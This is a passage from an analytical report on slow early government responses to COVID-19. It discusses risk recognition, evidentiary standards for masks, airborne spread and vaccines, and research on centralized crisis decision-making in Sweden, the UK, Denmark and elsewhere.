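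In Sweden, the Public Health Agency kept its risk rating at "very low" until three weeks into February, then raised it to "very high" within the next three weeks. Almost four weeks passed between the first Swedish case and the second, and Tegnell took the gap as a sign that the strategy was working. But it could also have meant that the agency was missing cases. By the second week of February, it had analysed samples from 130 suspected cases in a country of ten million people.

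The UK's scientific advisory group, SAGE, had been meeting regularly since the end of January, but the official risk rating stayed at "moderate" for six weeks. The minutes of its 13 March meeting record that things were "worse than we thought". On 3 March Johnson told the public that COVID-19 would be mild for the overwhelming majority of those who caught it. This was true, but people could not tell from it how many would die if most of the country caught the disease.

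Taiwan acted on much weaker evidence. At the end of December its officials didn't know what the virus was or whether it spread between people, so they treated it as a possible return of SARS and began with cheap measures. From 5 January they extended their checks to anyone who had been in Wuhan in the previous two weeks. By the end of March, Taiwan had 298 confirmed cases and two deaths. Sweden, with less than half the population, had 4,834 cases and 332 deaths, and its true number of cases was probably higher because it wasn't testing widely. Taiwan is an island, which makes border checks easier. South Korea, which had a more recent outbreak, of MERS in 2015, also responded quickly, with mass testing and contact tracing.

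### Plans that reassured people

The sociologist Lee Clarke coined the term "fantasy documents" for plans that give an impression of control over events nobody knows how to control. Boin and colleagues apply it to the pandemic plans of 2020. Many were out of date, some by as much as a decade, and governments hadn't regularly rehearsed them.

The plans also affected how experts read the evidence. They were based on the assumption that infected people would develop symptoms and see a doctor, and that health workers could then isolate them and trace their contacts. But many people with COVID-19 had mild symptoms or none. Robert Redfield, who led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, later said that a search based on symptoms would miss half the cases, and that his agency hadn't understood this until late February.

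Evidence against the assumption was available earlier. On 1 February Sweden's agency tweeted that there was no scientific evidence of spread during the incubation period, before symptoms appear. WHO said the next day that such spread was possible, and the agency passed the correction on to the public. But it still saw no need for quarantine and only asked people returning from China to watch for symptoms, even though that plan relied on people not spreading the virus before they had symptoms.

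Past success added to the confidence. Dutch officials pointed to their handling of the 2009 swine flu as evidence that their plans worked, but that flu was mild and had hardly tested them. On 2 March, the senior official in charge of crisis management in Sweden described the country's preparedness as good. A week later, a national survey found that most regions were short of protective equipment and test materials, or at risk of running short. By one estimate, the protective equipment in stock was enough to treat about 100 patients for two weeks.

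This is more direct evidence for the false confidence that Toshkov and colleagues suspected from their timing data. At least some of that confidence was probably real, though officials may say reassuring things in public without believing them. Timen later said that she had perhaps been overconfident, and Gommers said that he and his colleagues had been too optimistic.

### The UK Inquiry on February 2020

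The most detailed official judgment on a slow response comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which published its findings on political decision-making on 20 November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report* sums up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" and calls February 2020 a lost month. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the Inquiry, argues that the warning signs were there once scientists knew that China had far more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had spread beyond China.

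All four governments knew that up to 80 percent of the population could be infected in a reasonable worst case, but they didn't treat this as something that might happen within weeks. The Inquiry found that misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the UK was well prepared made this failure worse (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*).

Hallett, who doesn't advocate lockdowns, argues that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come earlier, the lockdown of 23 March might have been shorter or even unnecessary. The headlines, however, reported her statement that starting the lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48 percent, or about 23,000.

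The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, found two problems with how the Inquiry presented this estimate. Its February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected to the executive summary's claim that modelling had "established" the reduction, since every such model depends on uncertain assumptions. The regulator also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist who gave the evidence, that the model had simulated both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the compulsory lockdown starting a week earlier, so the 23,000 isn't an estimate of the effect of an earlier lockdown alone.

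In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He said that the academic paper behind the figure hadn't made the point about voluntary measures clear, and that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model.

The corrected version is more relevant for measuring the harm done by slow recognition, because a government that recognizes a threat a week late will tend to do everything a week late. The size of the estimate is also plausible. A 48 percent reduction means that the week's delay multiplied deaths by about 1.9. With simple exponential growth, that would happen if infections doubled about every seven days, and in March 2020 they were probably doubling faster than that.

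An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) calls the 48 percent figure "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 percent on average. But the meta-analysis estimates the effect of lockdowns, while the 48 percent comes from introducing a whole set of measures earlier, during rapid growth. The article also cites a study that found no lower excess deaths in countries that adopted lockdown policies earlier. This challenges the figure more directly, though governments facing worse outbreaks may also have acted sooner, which would hide some of the benefit of acting early.

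Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, raises a narrower objection in *Covid and the lockdown effect*. He argues that infections were probably already falling before each of the UK's three lockdowns. If so, much of the benefit in the model may have come from the voluntary measures and people's own caution. This would weaken the case for a compulsory lockdown on 16 March, but it is compatible with Hallett's view that milder measures might have been enough if introduced in time.

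The estimate also leaves out the cost of the restrictions. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the UK's measures cost more than ten times as much per year of life saved as the country's usual threshold for new medicines. It puts the total cost at £1 trillion and the years of life saved at 3 million at most. These figures cover the whole response, so they don't show whether acting a week earlier would have raised or lowered the cost.

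### Does memory of past epidemics explain speed?

People judge a new threat by comparing it with ones they know, and experts in different places had drawn different lessons from the same earlier outbreaks. Experts in countries that had struggled to control SARS knew how fast a virus could spread through a community. European experts had seen SARS, MERS and Ebola contained, and took this as a sign that containment worked. Boin and colleagues suggest that this may explain why experts with the same scientific knowledge gave different advice, but they have not tested the idea.

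Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong fit the explanation. But Boin and colleagues list New Zealand and Israel among the governments that grasped the threat at once, though neither country had had a major SARS or MERS outbreak. Canada isn't on that list, although SARS severely disrupted Toronto in 2003.

Some people without such memories learned by watching others. Managers of Oslo's nursing homes said that pictures from the rest of Europe had terrified them, and they banned all visits on 15 March. Sweden's national ban on nursing home visits came 16 days later.

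*Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19 mortality impact?* found a similarly uneven pattern in early deaths, but a real effect on recognition could be hard to find in such data, for several reasons:

- Few places had serious SARS or MERS outbreaks, and several of them are close to China and to each other. A model can't easily separate memory from geography, travel links or copying.
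- A yes-or-no variable for past experience treats very different outbreaks alike. An epidemic that overwhelmed hospitals may make officials more alert, while a mild one such as the 2009 swine flu may make them complacent.
- Deaths depend on much more than recognition, including the age of the population and the quality of hospitals.
- Studies that time school closures or lockdowns miss earlier testing and tracing.

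Memories of an earlier epidemic may have an effect despite the weak statistical results, but the East Asian cases don't establish one, because SARS left new institutions as well as memories. Swedish officials also knew about SARS and MERS, but Ekengren and colleagues find that this knowledge hadn't led to far-reaching preparations. Governments whose officials haven't lived through an epidemic can still copy the arrangements that other countries made after one.

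### What institutions can set up beforehand

One such arrangement is to have **named watchers** look for early signals, including unofficial ones like the forum posts that alerted Taiwan. Arguably, they should be separate from the people who run the response plan. In Sweden, the same agency judged the threat and managed much of the response, so warning that the virus would get through also meant warning that its own preparations might fail. Watchers also need to be able to raise false alarms without ruining their careers, or they will wait until they are sure before warning anyone.

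A **direct line to decision-makers** helps only if someone has to respond to the warnings sent through it. Tegnell attended an ECDC meeting on 18 and 19 February at which Germany warned that protective equipment had already sold out. At another meeting on 24 February, an ECDC official warned that other countries could see outbreaks like Italy's. On 27 February, Sweden's health agencies agreed to take stock of the regions' preparedness. Requiring recipients to answer each serious warning within a day or two, saying what they will do or why they will do nothing, might have saved a week.

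**Rehearsed scenarios** can make up for some of the missing experience. One lesson Hallett draws is the need to plan for multiple scenarios. None of the UK's governments had planned for a lockdown. A useful rehearsal would include cases where the plan's main assumption is false, such as a virus that spreads without symptoms. It would also make officials count their equipment before they need it.

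Ekengren and colleagues suggest adding eyewitness reports, film and exchanges of officials with places already in crisis, because Tegnell and others said they fully grasped the danger only when they saw footage from places like Italy's hospitals. But frightening footage may also make a minor outbreak look like a major one. Watchers could reduce that risk by including an estimate of the threat's likely size.

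## Deciding how much evidence is enough to act

Whether an agency acts on a threat depends on both its estimate of the threat's size and its evidentiary standard, which is how much evidence it requires before acting. Two agencies can agree that a new virus has a one in ten chance of causing a serious epidemic, yet one may restrict travel while the other asks for more data.

### Two ways to be wrong

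An institution can err by acting on a false alarm or by waiting while a real threat grows. Demanding stronger proof makes the first error less common and the second more common. Collecting more evidence can reduce both, but it takes time.

A small model shows how to trade one error against the other. Suppose that acting costs C, that delay adds harm D if the threat is real, and that waiting settles the question. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. An institution that acts now pays C either way. One that waits pays nothing if the threat isn't real, but C + D if it is, because it has suffered the delay and still has to act. Its expected cost is p(C + D), so waiting is better only when

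p(C + D) < C, which means p < C/(C + D)

If C = 1 and D = 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 percent. If C = 1 and D = 19, it is 1/20, or 5 percent. With a 10 percent chance of a real threat, the institution should wait in the first case, where the expected loss is 0.5 from waiting and 1 from acting. It should act in the second, where the expected loss is 2 from waiting and 1 from acting. Whether the same evidence is enough therefore depends on the action the institution is considering.

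Nobody knows p exactly, but often that doesn't matter. In the second case, an expert who puts p at 10 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent should both want to act.

The rule leaves out a lot. Waiting may not settle the question, and then the institution suffers the delay without learning anything. The action may prevent only a fraction e of the harm from delay, which raises the threshold to C/(C + eD). A measure that prevents half the harm in the second example therefore needs a probability of almost 10 percent instead of 5. D also grows with every day of an epidemic. False alarms waste effort and may lead people to ignore the next warning. The rule also adds up costs and harms as if the same people bore them, which is rarely true.

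### The case for precaution

Most of the literature on precautionary action comes from environmental policy. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures for lack of full scientific certainty. In *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, Kriebel, Kim and Greenhalgh (2025) argue that health agencies should adopt the same approach. They take up a recommendation from the Independent Panel, which argued that WHO could have told countries in January 2020 to assume the virus was spreading between people. In the Panel's view, that should be the presumption for any new pathogen of this type until evidence indicates otherwise.

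Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reply that every action carries risks of its own, so a principle of avoiding risk can't tell anyone what to do. Banning the pesticide DDT, for example, protects wildlife but may increase malaria. Kriebel and colleagues answer that a proper precautionary review would weigh both dangers and look for other ways to control mosquitoes. That is a fair answer, but such a review looks a lot like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. What remains distinctive is the default, meaning what an institution does while the evidence is unclear. (This is a broader idea than the early closures that the global school-closure study treated as precautionary.)

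### Why medicine asks for trials

Doctors have good reasons to distrust plausible treatments, because many patients recover anyway and a drug that looks promising in the laboratory may do nothing or cause harm. In March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19 on thin evidence. The UK's RECOVERY trial then found that 27 percent of patients who received it died within 28 days, against 25 percent of those given usual care, and the FDA withdrew the authorization in June. The same trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators from about 41 to 29 percent. RECOVERY also showed that trials don't have to be slow, since it started in March and announced both results by mid-June.

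The treatment trials were quick because the patients were already in hospital, the outcome was clear within a month, and doctors could assign treatments patient by patient. None of this holds for a measure that protects other people in a crowd. Medical standards also usually require more evidence for recommending a treatment than for doing nothing, which Kriebel and colleagues trace to the duty to "first do no harm". That makes sense for a drug with unknown side effects, but less so for a cheap precaution during an epidemic, when doing nothing also harms people.

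### Masks for the public

In early 2020, WHO, the US Surgeon General and Canada's chief public health officer discouraged people without symptoms from wearing masks (van der Linden and Savoie, 2020, *Does Collective Interest or Self-Interest Motivate Mask Usage*). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began recommending cloth face coverings on 3 April. Scotland followed on 28 April and England on 11 May, according to *Information sharing practices during the COVID-19 pandemic*. WHO changed its advice on 5 June.

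By April the uncertainty was about the remedy rather than the threat, so p in the rule becomes the probability that masks reduce infections. *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* (Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) summarized the evidence. One review had pooled ten randomized trials of masks against influenza and found a relative risk of 0.78, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.51 to 1.20. The best estimate was that masks prevented about a fifth of infections, but the data were compatible with anything from half as many infections to a fifth more. An institution will read this as no proven benefit if it mainly fears false positives, and as a probable benefit, measured imprecisely, if it mainly fears false negatives.

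Greenhalgh and Schmid's group took the second view. They argued that masks were cheap, that the disease was deadly, and that even limited protection could save lives. They also doubted that the trials applied. In one, people wore their masks less than half the time, and volunteers in a flu study have less reason to keep a mask on than people trying to survive a pandemic.

Graham Martin and colleagues objected that the precautionary principle normally restrains new interventions with unknown downsides, but was being used to promote one, mask-wearing by the public. They worried that people would use masks badly, neglect other precautions and leave hospitals short of masks. In *Urgency and uncertainty*, a letter to the BMJ, they complained that some of the advocacy rested "more on eminence than evidence".

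Greenhalgh's reply, *Face coverings for the public* (2020), pointed out that almost all the trials had tested whether a mask protects its wearer. The policy question was whether it protects other people, which researchers call source control. Trial evidence on that question was absent rather than weak. This is her best argument, but it also means that nobody had shown that source control worked across a population.

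Her positive evidence was uneven. She cited a model in which the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, falls below 1 if 60 percent of people wear masks that are 60 percent effective. With the starting value of 2.4 that she also cites, this works only if masks block 60 percent of the virus both leaving and reaching the wearer (2.4 × 0.64 × 0.64 is about 0.98). If masks protect only other people, the number falls only to about 1.5 and the epidemic keeps growing.

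WHO changed its advice on public masking in June 2020, and Maria Van Kerkhove, its technical lead on COVID-19, attributed the change to studies from the preceding weeks (RNZ, 2020). But WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) still described public masking as "not yet supported by high quality or direct scientific evidence". It recommended masks anyway where the virus was spreading widely and people couldn't keep their distance, citing spread from people without symptoms, observational studies and people's own preferences. It also advised clinical staff in affected areas to wear medical masks throughout their shifts, although no study had evaluated the practice.

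So WHO had lowered its standard as well as updated its evidence. It could probably have done so two months earlier, since Greenhalgh and Schmid's group was already citing research in April on spread before symptoms. Shortages were a good reason to keep medical masks for hospitals, but that reason didn't apply to cloth masks. Shortages are also a drawback of acting and don't affect whether masks work.

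### What later mask trials found

The trials that eventually took place during the pandemic support both sides less than either would like.

In Denmark, Bundgaard and colleagues (2020) advised about half of some 6,000 people, chosen at random, to wear surgical masks outside the home. After a month, 1.8 percent of the mask group and 2.1 percent of the others had caught the virus. The result was compatible with anything from a 46 percent reduction in infections to a 23 percent increase. Fewer than half of the mask group said they had followed the advice fully, and the trial tested only whether masks protected the wearer.

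Abaluck and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger trial in Bangladesh, with about 340,000 adults in 600 villages. Promoting masks raised their use from 13 to 42 percent and cut symptomatic infections confirmed by blood test by about 9 percent. The reduction was 11 percent for surgical masks, while the result for cloth masks was too uncertain to show a benefit. Because whole villages received masks, the trial could detect source control. The trial also weakens Greenhalgh's claim that such experiments are usually impractical. But masks may not explain the whole effect, because villagers knew which group they were in, researchers took blood only from people who reported symptoms, and physical distancing also increased in the mask villages.

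The 2023 update of Cochrane's review of medical trials concluded that masks in the community probably make little or no difference. The relative risk for laboratory-confirmed infections was 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.42. Only two of the trials comparing masks with no masks took place during the pandemic, and many participants in the older trials rarely wore their masks. Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, said that the results were inconclusive and that it was misleading to read the review as proof that masks don't work.

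These results suggest that recommending masks is unlikely to have a large effect but could plausibly have a small one. A small effect can justify low-burden, temporary advice during a fast-growing epidemic, but it is a much weaker basis for requiring masks for years, where C is higher. Martin and colleagues were right that advocates had overstated the science, but that doesn't make the precautionary advice of spring 2020 wrong.

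### Whether the virus was airborne

Airborne transmission was a harder case because some health agencies went beyond waiting for proof and announced that the virus did not spread through the air. Most of the dates below come from *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021).

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2020 | A WHO video explains that droplets travel about a metre and quickly settle |
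| 9 March 2020 | Japan's government asks people to avoid places that are closed, crowded and involve close contact |
| 28 March 2020 | WHO tweets that COVID-19 is "NOT airborne" |
| 9 July 2020 | WHO accepts that it can't rule out short-range spread through aerosols in crowded, badly ventilated rooms |
| 13 October 2020 | WHO adopts Japan's message in its advice to the public |
| March 2021 | WHO recommends ventilating indoor spaces |
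| End of April 2021 | WHO's public guidance states that people can catch the virus by inhaling aerosols |

Aerosols are particles small enough to float in the air. If they carry the virus, ventilation matters and staying a metre apart isn't enough. WHO's experts thought droplets were the main route because most infections happened at close range. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so close-range infections don't show which route is the main one.

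More than 200 scientists published an open letter in July 2020 asking health agencies to recognize airborne spread. Benedetta Allegranzi, a technical lead at WHO, responded that there was some evidence but that it was "not definitive" (KPBS, 2020). A month earlier, WHO had called for high-quality research on the question, including randomized trials. Trials probably could not have settled the question soon, because researchers would have had to vary something like ventilation across many buildings. When evidence is this hard to get, waiting for it can do harm and has no obvious end. In April 2021, the chair of WHO's expert group on infection control was still asking for "a much higher level of scientific evidence".

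Japan's officials also acted without proof. They had traced clusters of cases to crowded, badly ventilated places, and they advised people to avoid them while saying they didn't yet know how much this would help. Following the advice was a small burden, so officials didn't need much evidence to give it. Japan had far fewer deaths than most western countries, though more than Taiwan, but it differed from the West in too many other ways for anyone to attribute the difference to this advice.

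WHO's defenders had a reasonable case. Only some air samples from hospital rooms contained traces of the virus, and traces don't show that the virus can still infect anyone. Allegranzi told Scientific American (*Mounting Evidence Suggests Coronavirus Is Airborne*) that distancing and masks would partly control aerosols anyway. Greenhalgh took a leading part in the dispute that she and her colleagues analysed, and in *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* she accepts that most of her opponents were sincere.

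The defence is weaker for the 28 March tweet. Saying "We don't know yet" would have matched the evidence. The flat denial made it harder for WHO to change its advice later, and may have encouraged national agencies to dismiss the idea.

Treating "airborne" as a single yes-or-no question also grouped together measures with very different costs. Opening a window costs almost nothing, while giving every nurse an N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters fine particles, is expensive and was impossible in some places in early 2020. Opening windows should therefore require much less evidence than issuing respirators.

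In April 2020 Quebec's nurses' union asked for N95 respirators in care homes. In June the province's public health director prohibited them except for a few procedures, although the health minister later confirmed that the province had enough. By July more than 17,000 of Quebec's health workers had caught the virus. When a labour tribunal sided with the nurses in March 2021, 109 health professionals wrote in protest. They wanted an estimate of how many respirators it would take to prevent one infection, weighed against harms such as skin lesions and fatigue.

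The best trial does not settle whether N95 respirators protect better than medical masks. Loeb and colleagues (2022) compared the two among about 1,000 health workers in four countries. Infections were 14 percent more frequent with medical masks, but the confidence interval ran from 23 percent less frequent to 69 percent more. The researchers concluded that medical masks were not inferior. They had decided in advance to treat anything short of a doubling as acceptable, although a nurse might have chosen a stricter limit.

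Before COVID-19, a Canadian commission on the 2003 SARS outbreak, which killed 44 people in Ontario, concluded that health services can't wait for scientific certainty before taking reasonable steps. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached a similar view in March 2026. According to its *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the first hospital guidance was flawed, and future guidance should assume that every plausible route of transmission is possible until there is sufficient evidence against it. This reverses the burden of proof, but someone still has to decide which routes are plausible and what evidence is sufficient.

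### When precaution slowed the vaccine rollout

Precaution can also delay a response. On 11 March 2021 Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain did the same on 15 March. Germany's vaccine regulator had counted seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, where it would have expected about one. The European Medicines Agency maintained throughout that the benefits outweighed the risks. On 18 March it confirmed this after a review, and Germany, France and Italy resumed using the vaccine the next day.

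The clots were a real risk, and in April the agency listed them as a very rare side effect. But the pauses came while infections were rising in much of Europe, so both pausing and continuing could lead to deaths, and "better safe than sorry" didn't help in choosing between them.

Whether it was right to pause the AstraZeneca vaccine depended on age. On 7 April 2021 the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre published estimates for people with a low risk of exposure to the virus. Among 100,000 people in their twenties, the vaccine would prevent 0.8 intensive care admissions over 16 weeks and cause 1.1 serious clots. Among 100,000 people in their sixties, it would prevent 14.1 admissions and cause 0.2 clots. Pausing it for young people was defensible, especially where other vaccines were available, but pausing it for everyone probably did more harm than good. Faranda and colleagues (2021)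 modelled the interruption in France and Italy and estimated that it would lead to far more deaths than the clots would, even on pessimistic assumptions about the side effect.

Germany's advisers had trouble with the evidence for both older and younger people. In January they recommended the vaccine only for people under 65, because the trials had included too few older people. By the end of March they recommended it mainly for people over 60.

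There is little sign that the pauses reassured people that regulators take side effects seriously, though a pause may have that effect. In a YouGov poll that month, 55 percent of Germans and 61 percent of French people called the vaccine unsafe, a sharp rise since February. News of the deaths would have worried people anyway, so the poll can't show how much of the rise the pauses caused.

### A standard fixed in advance

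The FDA published its requirements for authorizing new COVID-19 vaccines before it saw any results. In June 2020 it announced that a vaccine should be at least 50 percent effective in a large trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30 percent. In October it added that half of the participants should have been followed for at least two months after their last dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. Donald Trump, who wanted a vaccine before the November election, called the new rule a "political hit job".

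Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first results on 9 November. They applied for authorization on 20 November, after reaching the two-month mark, and received it on 11 December. Their vaccine was 95 percent effective, with a lower bound of about 90 percent. Nobody had to argue about whether that was enough, or wonder whether officials had changed the standard to suit the president or the company.

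A published standard can still be wrong. The FDA didn't explain how it had weighed deaths during the wait against the risk of a bad vaccine, and Britain authorized the same vaccine nine days earlier. A trial of this size also couldn't reliably detect a side effect that affects one person in 100,000. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine met the same standard, and in April 2021 US officials paused its use for ten days over the same type of clot. They had not decided beforehand what evidence would justify stopping a vaccine's use.

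### Writing the standard down

A designer can state beforehand what evidence justifies each early precaution and when someone will review it, as the FDA did for vaccines. Reversible precautions need less evidence, because an institution that can stop a measure at the review risks only the cost up to that date, c. Waiting leads to a loss of D if the threat is real, so it is better than acting only when the probability of the threat, p, is below c/D. A measure that costs 0.1 a week, with a review after two weeks, has a c of 0.2. With D = 4, the threshold is 5 percent, compared with 20 percent for the full commitment in the first example.

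For a new respiratory virus, such a schedule might look like this:

| Evidence | Step it justifies | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained pneumonia cluster; spread between people unknown | Isolate suspected patients; protect the staff who treat them against airborne spread | After two weeks |
| Confirmed spread between people abroad | Expand testing; advise people to avoid crowded, badly ventilated rooms | After two weeks |
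| Local cases with no known source | Limit large gatherings; recommend masks | Every two weeks |
| A rare side effect well above its expected rate | Stop using the product in groups for whom the risk may exceed the benefit | Within three days |

The entries are only illustrations, and real ones would need estimates of cost and harm. Kriebel and colleagues suggest asking whether an agency's methods can recognize evidence that is limited but good enough for a low-risk step. Each entry should also name the findings that would end the measure. Otherwise the review can turn into another request for more research, as happened with airborne spread.

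Some steps are less reversible than they look. European governments could restart vaccination within days, but they couldn't restore confidence in the vaccine as quickly. A new threat may also produce evidence that fits none of the rows in the schedule, and officials then need to be free to depart from it. Requiring them to publish their reasons would make it harder for them to demand more evidence just because acting is inconvenient.

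## Deciding who decides

An institution with enough evidence to act still needs someone to make the decision. In a crisis, governments tend to hand more decisions to fewer people at the top. *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands* (Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers, 2024) uses the term "centralization reflex" for the belief that this works better. Far more research has tested whether organizations centralize under threat than whether centralizing makes them faster.

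### Threat rigidity

In 1981 the organizational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that a threat changes decision-making through two mechanisms. People use less information, because they narrow their attention and rely on what they already believe. Control also tightens, as influence passes to fewer people higher up. Both mechanisms favour whatever response people know best. This is the theory of threat rigidity, and it covers three levels:

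- **Individuals** concentrate on the most obvious cues and may miss warnings or instructions.
- **Groups** close ranks behind their leaders, press for agreement and play down dissenting views.
- **Organizations** centralize authority, make procedures more formal and cut costs. Their communication channels overload, so managers fall back on prior knowledge.

According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, Staw and colleagues thought rigidity could raise both an organization's chances of surviving and its chances of failing. A well-learned response to a familiar threat is quick and probably right, but the same response to a new threat may be just as quick and make things worse. The pandemic plans of 2020 had this problem because officials had designed them for a virus that causes symptoms before it spreads.

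Staw and colleagues predicted that a group unites behind its leaders if it blames the threat on something outside and expects to overcome it, a condition that later writers often leave out. If the group blames its own failings or expects to lose, they predicted that dissent grows and leaders lose support. They also suggested a different cause for groupthink, in which a group settles on a bad decision because nobody wants to disagree. The psychologist Irving Janis had attributed groupthink to how close-knit the groups were, but all of his cases also involved an outside threat, which might have been the real cause.

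Threat rigidity is a poor explanation for the delay in February 2020, because officials who rate a risk as low don't feel threatened by it. If the theory applies to COVID-19, its effects should appear mainly from March, when hospitals began to fill.

### Testing the theory on groups

Staw and colleagues based their theory on existing research, and much of the research on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. Later experiments on groups supported only part of the theory. In *Group Decision Making Under Threat* (1985), Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly had teams run companies in a management simulation. Threatened teams used less information, as the theory predicts, but they didn't centralize control.

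Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested centralization more directly, with 78 students at a US Navy technical school. Each student saw his partner on video, either a lieutenant who outranked him or a seaman whom he outranked. They looked at 25 slides, each showing two checkerboard patterns, and had to say which pattern contained more white. The student made a choice, saw his partner's choice, which usually differed, and then made a final decision. To create stress, the researchers told some students that a little tear gas would enter the room during the task and that only their own score would count for the team. (There was no tear gas.)

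The table gives the share of disagreements in which students kept their original choice.

| Partner's rank | No stress | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the student's | 73% | 60% |
| Higher than the student's | 57% | 41% |

Under stress, students who outranked their partners gave way to them more often, and the change was about as large as among students whose partners outranked them. If stress centralized authority, the higher-ranked students should have listened to their partners less. Driskell and Salas suggest that people under stress want a second opinion, or want to share responsibility for a possible failure.

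The experiment is weak evidence about governments. It measured how willing people were to change their minds, but the student always made the final decision. The slides had no right answer, so listening more couldn't improve the result. Driskell and Salas also point out that a leader with only one colleague has no one else to consult, while the head of a large organization may get too much information and rely on a few trusted people. Stress could therefore make small groups more open and large organizations more centralized.

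More deference from junior people can be dangerous when the person in charge is wrong or unable to act. Driskell and Salas describe a flight simulator study in which captains pretended to become partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer didn't take over.

The literature doesn't settle how common threat rigidity is. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review in the Journal of Management, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) found that the theory is popular in many fields but researchers have often strayed from its assumptions and core arguments. They call for clearer definitions of which threats produce rigidity, more research on what strengthens or weakens it, and studies that follow organizations over time. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing For Resilience*, had already objected that scholars treat rigid responses as inevitable.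 It seems safest for planners to treat threat rigidity as a tendency to watch for.

### Crises without centralization

*Crisis Decision-Making* ('t Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin, 1993) used comparative case studies of real crises to reconsider the thesis that crises centralize government. It found that governments also respond by decentralizing, formally or informally, by not making decisions, or by becoming paralyzed.

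In formal decentralization, the rules assign decisions to lower levels. In informal decentralization, local officials start making decisions on their own, often because they can't wait for instructions. Non-decision making means leaders leave an issue alone, and paralysis means they can't reach a decision. The Dutch health minister left powers unused in early 2020, which looks like non-decision making. Naming a central decision-maker therefore doesn't guarantee a decision, and it can cause delay if everyone below waits for that person to act.

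The Netherlands also shows that whether a system is "centralized" depends on the level of government. A fireworks factory exploded in Enschede in 2000, and a fire in a crowded bar in Volendam killed 14 young people a few months later. In response, the government pooled local emergency services in 25 safety regions. Under a law in force since 2010, the mayor of a region's largest city directs the response to a crisis there. This centralized power for a small town, but left the country with 25 regional crisis managers. During COVID-19, these managers took the leading role in carrying out national policy.

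Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers also suggest that if leaders gain centralized power only once a situation counts as a crisis, some may be too keen to declare one, while others may let a problem grow until it qualifies. They don't test this, but if they're right, centralizing late could slow the early response.

### What Danish managers reported

Denmark is useful for studying centralization because its national and local responses diverged. The Nordic countries traditionally handle crises at the lowest possible level, according to nordics.info's *Scandinavian Municipalities and COVID-19*. But in 2020 Denmark's national leaders took charge. Nielsen's *The Queen's Gambit* describes strong, centralized leadership and one of the fastest and hardest lockdowns in Europe. The lockdown took effect on 16 March, 18 days after the country's first confirmed case.

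Sweden was at the other end of the scale in the first months, according to the disaster researcher Rasmus Dahlberg in NordForsk's *Political top-down management trumped Nordic crisis management principles*. The government left crisis management to the health authorities. Sweden's arrangement was still centralised in one sense, because much depended on the judgment of a single agency, which rated the risk as very low until late February. The comparison doesn't establish that central control made Denmark faster, because the countries also differed in what their decision-makers believed about the virus and which measures they favoured.

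Foged and Houlberg (2026) surveyed Danish local government managers for *How Stakes Vary and Influence Crisis Decision-Making*. Managers reported more centralized decision-making if they worked in high-stakes policy areas or were more active in a central crisis management team. They also reported more "principled" decision-making, a term that *Responding to the COVID-19 crisis* uses for basing all decisions on a core value rather than trying things out and adjusting quickly. These results support the idea that greater danger leads to centralization. But managers on a central crisis team may also have reported more centralization because they saw the central decisions being made.

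Bentzen and Torfing (2023), in *COVID-19-induced governance transformation*, describe almost the opposite experience. They drew on a survey of the chief executives of all 98 Danish municipalities, which had an 84 percent response rate, as well as 14 interviews and several surveys of middle managers and staff. Of the chief executives, 73 percent reported growing collaboration that they hoped to keep. Many also described fewer rules, less monitoring and more freedom for frontline staff. One municipality set up a depot for protective equipment in 14 days without putting anyone in charge of it.

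Several chief executives thought this had made them much faster. "Things that normally take weeks now take an hour," one reported. Another explained that decisions normally required consulting everybody and sending out the agenda three weeks ahead. Some of the speed came from dropping procedure, which a centralized organization could do too. Dropping procedure also made decisions less democratic, and one chief executive warned that elected politicians wouldn't accept being bystanders next time.

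These two accounts of Danish local government are compatible. National leaders decided to close and reopen schools, and local staff worked out how to do it. Middle managers reported in the surveys that national health rules partly replaced the local rules their municipalities had relaxed. A municipality could also reserve its most serious decisions for a crisis team and delegate everyday ones.

A study of Danish hospitals suggests that this distinction matters. *Do public frontline managers involve frontline professionals in managerial decision-making* (Østergaard-Nielsen, 2024) asked 169 doctors in 143 departments to recall how much their clinical directors had involved them in decisions before and during the first wave. It separated operational decisions, about solving day-to-day problems, from strategic ones, about goals and priorities. It then compared each doctor's answers for the two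 periods, which removed the effect of fixed differences between departments, such as size.

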